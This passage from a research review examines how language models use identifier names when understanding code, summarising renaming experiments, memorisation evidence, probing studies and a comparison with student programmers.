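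These cases show that differences in vocabulary do not always prevent a model from finding a result, but they are much weaker evidence of how it does so. GPT-5 could search the web for the Erdős problems, so it may have tried many phrases, opened the papers and compared each one with the problem. It could do this by reading well, without having linked the two ideas during training. The connection between problem 515 and the 1984 paper was already in print, on page 27 of a 256-page survey that GPT-5 found later. Most of the accounts also describe successes, and nobody knows how many solutions the searches missed.

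An example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers is closer to recall. He asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, given that a bell-shaped curve bounded both the functions and their Fourier transforms. The model produced a proof in 22 seconds using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which Gowers had not heard of. His question described a situation in which the lemma is useful, and the model supplied the name. But textbooks discuss this lemma alongside compactness, so the model could have produced the name simply by associating words that often occur together.

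Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave a correct proof of a lower bound without mentioning any source. They later found that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. Bubeck and colleagues think that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. When asked about the problem again in a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

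The model may have learned the proof and the paper's title without reliably connecting them, or it may have worked out the proof from standard techniques. The conversations fit both explanations, and nobody examined the model's hidden states.

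## Understanding programs when their names are removed

Programs allow a cleaner test than the rewritten theorems in *TREAT*, some of which may no longer have expressed quite the same idea. With a program, researchers can change the identifiers, run both versions to confirm that they behave alike, and ask a model about each. For example, these three Python functions all use Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. The first has its original names, the second has anonymous ones, and the third has misleading ones:

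```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a

def func0(var0, var1):
    while var1:
        var0, var1 = var1, var0 % var1
    return var0

def average(total, count):
    while count:
        total, count = count, total % count
    return total
```

Given 48 and 18, each function computes the remainders 12, 6 and 0, then returns 6. A reader who trusted the third function's name would expect 48/18, or about 2.67.

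Renaming is safe only if every occurrence of a name gets the same replacement and different names stay different. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts this with replacing each occurrence independently, which breaks the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. Library functions usually have to keep their names because the program could not find them otherwise. Renaming therefore seldom removes every clue. In the functions above, `%` still shows that the calculation involves remainders.

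### Summaries and predicted outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise programs before and after renaming. Some programs were Python classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it, and others were solutions to programming contest problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and the table gives the scores out of 100:

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest programs, original | Contest programs, renamed |
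|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game from the original code, but from the renamed version it described only how the program updates a grid and increases the numbers in neighbouring cells. Renaming removed less information from the contest programs, because their variable names had a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in the classes.

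Some of the loss is unavoidable. A class that adds to and subtracts from a number could represent a bank account or a warehouse's stock, and only the names distinguish the two. A vague summary of the renamed version may therefore be the best one possible. The scores also depend on GPT-4o, which graded its own summaries as well as those of other models.

Predicting a program's output is a better test, because the answer depends only on the code and the input. Even so, renaming lowered accuracy in a first experiment from 85.7 to 76.1 per cent for classes and from 85.4 to 71.2 per cent for contest programs. Le and colleagues then compared four ways of renaming, using only programs with many possible paths through the code. That left 37 classes and 96 contest programs, which they ran five times each. Averaged over the same four models, the accuracy in per cent was:

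| Names | Example | Classes | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | `var1`, `method1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike strings | Long runs of nearly identical characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Look-alike strings hurt performance the most, but they make variables hard to tell apart as well as removing the names' meaning, so a model may have confused one variable with another. On the contest programs, misleading names did less harm than placeholders, which would be surprising if models relied heavily on what names mean. The prompt told the models to work through the program step by step, which may have protected them from being misled.

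The samples are also small. One class out of 37 is worth 2.7 percentage points, so GPT-4o's fall from 76.6 to 70.2 per cent when placeholders replaced the names amounts to two or three classes. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

### Outputs that follow a false name

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Superstition*, found much larger effects from misleading names. They took the names from another program, the donor, and gave them to the program under test. In one task, a model had to decide whether a program matched a description, where guessing would be right half the time. In another, it had to complete a partly written function without seeing a description of the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

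| Model | Matching: original | Placeholders | Misleading | Completion: original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Shen and colleagues tested whether names borrowed from another program pull a model towards that program's meaning or only confuse it. The models had to choose between a correct description of the program and a description of the one that supplied the names. With the original names or placeholders, three of the four models chose correctly about 99 per cent of the time. With the borrowed names, their accuracy fell to between 73 and 79 per cent. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 93 to 52 per cent, close to the 50 per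 cent expected by chance.

The code alone was enough for three of the models to choose the right description, but a false name often outweighed it. In one completion example, the function was supposed to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model instead counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the counts, even though the function's first line still calculated a mean.

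The function's name seems to matter most. Changing only that name left summaries further from the reference descriptions than changing only a parameter or variable name did. Function names appeared just 1.1 times per program on average, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. A function's name often states the whole idea, as "Bayes' theorem" does, while a variable's name usually describes one part of it.

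Summaries are scored by counting the words they share with a reference summary, which can exaggerate the role of names. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on the original programs and 15.0 when placeholders replaced the names. It also scored 15.0 when the researchers kept the names but put all the tokens in random order, which destroys the program, so plausible words are evidently enough to earn a large part of the score.

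As a control, Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determines the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, sometimes upwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Names therefore matter less when nearby code makes the answer clear. But these questions were also easier, and the researchers changed only one name in each program.

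Showing the models examples with misleading names, or telling them to replace all names with placeholders before answering, reduced the loss in performance but did not eliminate it. The researchers also trained three smaller models on programs with placeholders. This raised CodeT5's score for summarizing programs with misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score on the original programs from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mix preserved the score on the original programs, but raised the score on misleading names only to 12.3.

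### Do newer models still depend on names?

All the models that Shen and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested three more recent ones on predicting the outputs of short Python functions. They replaced the names with common but irrelevant ones from popular Python projects. They also tried restructuring the code without changing its behaviour, and keeping the code but changing the inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

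| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 |

Removing the names hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by more than 23 points after renaming, but it fell by almost as much when only the inputs changed. It also fell to about 76 per cent on the original functions and inputs when the researchers added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. The loss of names is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of GPT-5.2's drop after renaming. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the published test, which would explain why almost any change lowered its accuracy, but Spiess and colleagues did not establish this.

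GPT-5.4 seems more stable on a related task, judging whether an edit to a program was correct. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that the model's performance hardly changed when the code was rewritten in ways that preserve its meaning. This result is for such rewrites in general, not renaming in particular.

Wrong names can also persist in a newer model's output even when the model seems to understand the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a physics simulation that a tool had made hard to read. The encoded names were plausible but wrong. For example, the strength of a repulsive force was called `attraction`. Claude kept wrong names in the readable version it produced, although its comments described the operation correctly in 15 of 17 runs. Claude corrected such names when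 the code was readable from the start. The study covers only two programs, and the author, who knew which names were wrong, was the only person who judged the comments.

Claude's comments suggest that a model can output a wrong name without misinterpreting the program. Because the task was to restore a program, a model might reasonably treat decoded names as part of the original. The model that completed `even_odd_count`, however, changed the calculation itself.

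### Names as links to prose or as cues for memorised programs

A name can help a model in two ways, only the first of which involves a link between code and prose. The name may connect the code to knowledge from other kinds of text, as `gcd` connects the loop above to what textbooks say about common divisors. Or it may help the model recall a program it has memorised, perhaps along with its output.

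In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a Java program used a function called `binomialCoefficient` to compute the number of ways to choose two things from three. The model recognised the name and applied the formula instead of tracing the program. This shortcut is useful as long as the name is accurate, but it would give the wrong answer if the program contained a mistake.

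When GPT-3.5-turbo completed `even_odd_count`, it also seems to have followed the meaning of the words in the name rather than reciting the program that usually has that name. In HumanEval, the same collection of programming tasks, the name belongs to another problem, whose solution counts the even and odd digits of a whole number and returns both counts. GPT-3.5-turbo instead wrote a function that counts the even and odd numbers in a list and returns the difference.

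Le and colleagues also found direct evidence for the second reading. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model still gave the output from the original test. To make chance matches unlikely, they left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. On contest programs, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 2 times with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on contest programs, so the effect varies between models. The counts are also too small to explain most of the lost accuracy.

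Memory also matters for larger tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from widely used open-source projects. After the researchers removed familiar cues from the projects' code, the agents did worse and needed more steps to find the relevant parts. The same kinds of change did not lower their success rate on newer tasks, as they should have if they had only made the code harder to understand.

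But a loss after renaming does not prove memorisation. *ALIAS* (2026) examines models that write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about a third fewer correct specifications after renaming. The loss was concentrated in 78 tasks that required particular names but did not list them. Renaming made these names random, so no model could have guessed them. In the 33 tasks that listed every name, the loss was 7.3 points and could have been due to chance.

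*ALIAS* also separates the two effects by comparing tasks that models had and had not seen in training. Training made the text of the seen tasks more predictable to the models, and renaming removed about half of that gain, even for keywords and structure that had not changed. This suggests that names help models retrieve memorised text. But renaming also lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, where memory of the solution could not have helped.

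Both readings therefore have support, and one model may use names in both ways. These experiments provide little evidence about the vocabulary claim because they remove names only from the question, not from the training text.

### Recognising an idea from structure alone

Language models often succeed on familiar algorithms when the names in the code are removed, so they don't understand code only through its names. One contest program turns a string into a palindrome by comparing the characters at equal distances from its two ends and writing the smaller one in both places. Le and colleagues report that models described it the same way before and after renaming. Renaming also caused only small losses on contest programs in general, and placeholders hardly mattered for three models when they chose between two descriptions.

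This could still be memorisation. Thousands of people have written Euclid's algorithm with different variable names, so a model may have learned the common pattern of `while`, swap and `%` without representing what it computes. Recognising an unusual implementation would be better evidence of understanding, just as recognising a theorem in an unfamiliar form is.

Restoring names to anonymous code tests the link in the other direction, from structure to words. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models code from 51 Java projects after a tool had replaced its class, method and field names. The models recovered at most 16.4 per cent of the original names exactly. Field names were the easiest, with at most 32.9 per cent recovered. Exact matches understate the models' success because names with similar meanings count as wrong. In one example, a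 Qwen model correctly renamed a method from `g` to `isReadable`, but suggested `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`.

That method also called the library functions `isFileURL` and `canRead`, whose names had not changed. The model could have derived `isReadable` from `canRead` with little understanding of the rest of the code. Queyrut and colleagues' results therefore show what models can infer from structure and the remaining names together.

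Hidden states provide some evidence that a program's structure matters even without names. Vasson and colleagues trained probes to detect a variable's role in a program, and also replaced the variable's name with a neutral one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' scores fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to about 0.88. A classifier given only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49. When the researchers instead edited the code so that the variable no longer had its role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, but still classified about 70 per cent of the edited variables as having the role.

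In Gemma 3 4B, the same study found a feature that responds both to a loop that keeps the smallest value in a list and to a sentence about finding "the lowest fares". The feature seems to link what code does with what prose says, but it may have responded only to the name of the loop's variable, `min`. A simple test would be to rename the variable and check whether the feature still responds. This objection applies less to the argument names that Wu and colleagues found in hidden states, since those names usually did not appear in the program.

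### How programmers use names

People also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that descriptive names help programmers find errors faster, and that misleading clues can give programmers a false first impression of what a program does. The question is therefore whether models correct a false impression as well as people do.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. No student saw the same function twice. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the functions to seven small models. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the students and the two strongest models:

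| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Meaningless names hardly affected either model, but misleading names lowered their scores by 10 to 12 points. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, and none of the seven models showed the same improvement. That comparison is based on few answers, though, and the students were undergraduates rather than professional programmers.

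Students' accuracy changed little overall because it fell in one programming language and rose in the other. In JavaScript, it fell from 43 per cent with the original names to 21 per cent with meaningless names and 26 per cent with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38 per cent to 53 and 50 per cent respectively. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that changing the names made them trace the code more carefully. Each figure comes from only 47 to 67 answers, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

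The students' response times fit this explanation better than their accuracy does. They averaged 140 seconds on the original code and took about a minute longer on the altered versions. When names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, as expected if students had to notice that a name was false and then work out what the function did from its code.

The experiment also understates the value of good names. Every function was called `myFunct` in the original and meaningless versions, so even the original lacked the most informative name. The misleading version gave functions descriptive but false names, which may account for part of the harm to the models. That would agree with Shen and colleagues' finding that function names matter most.
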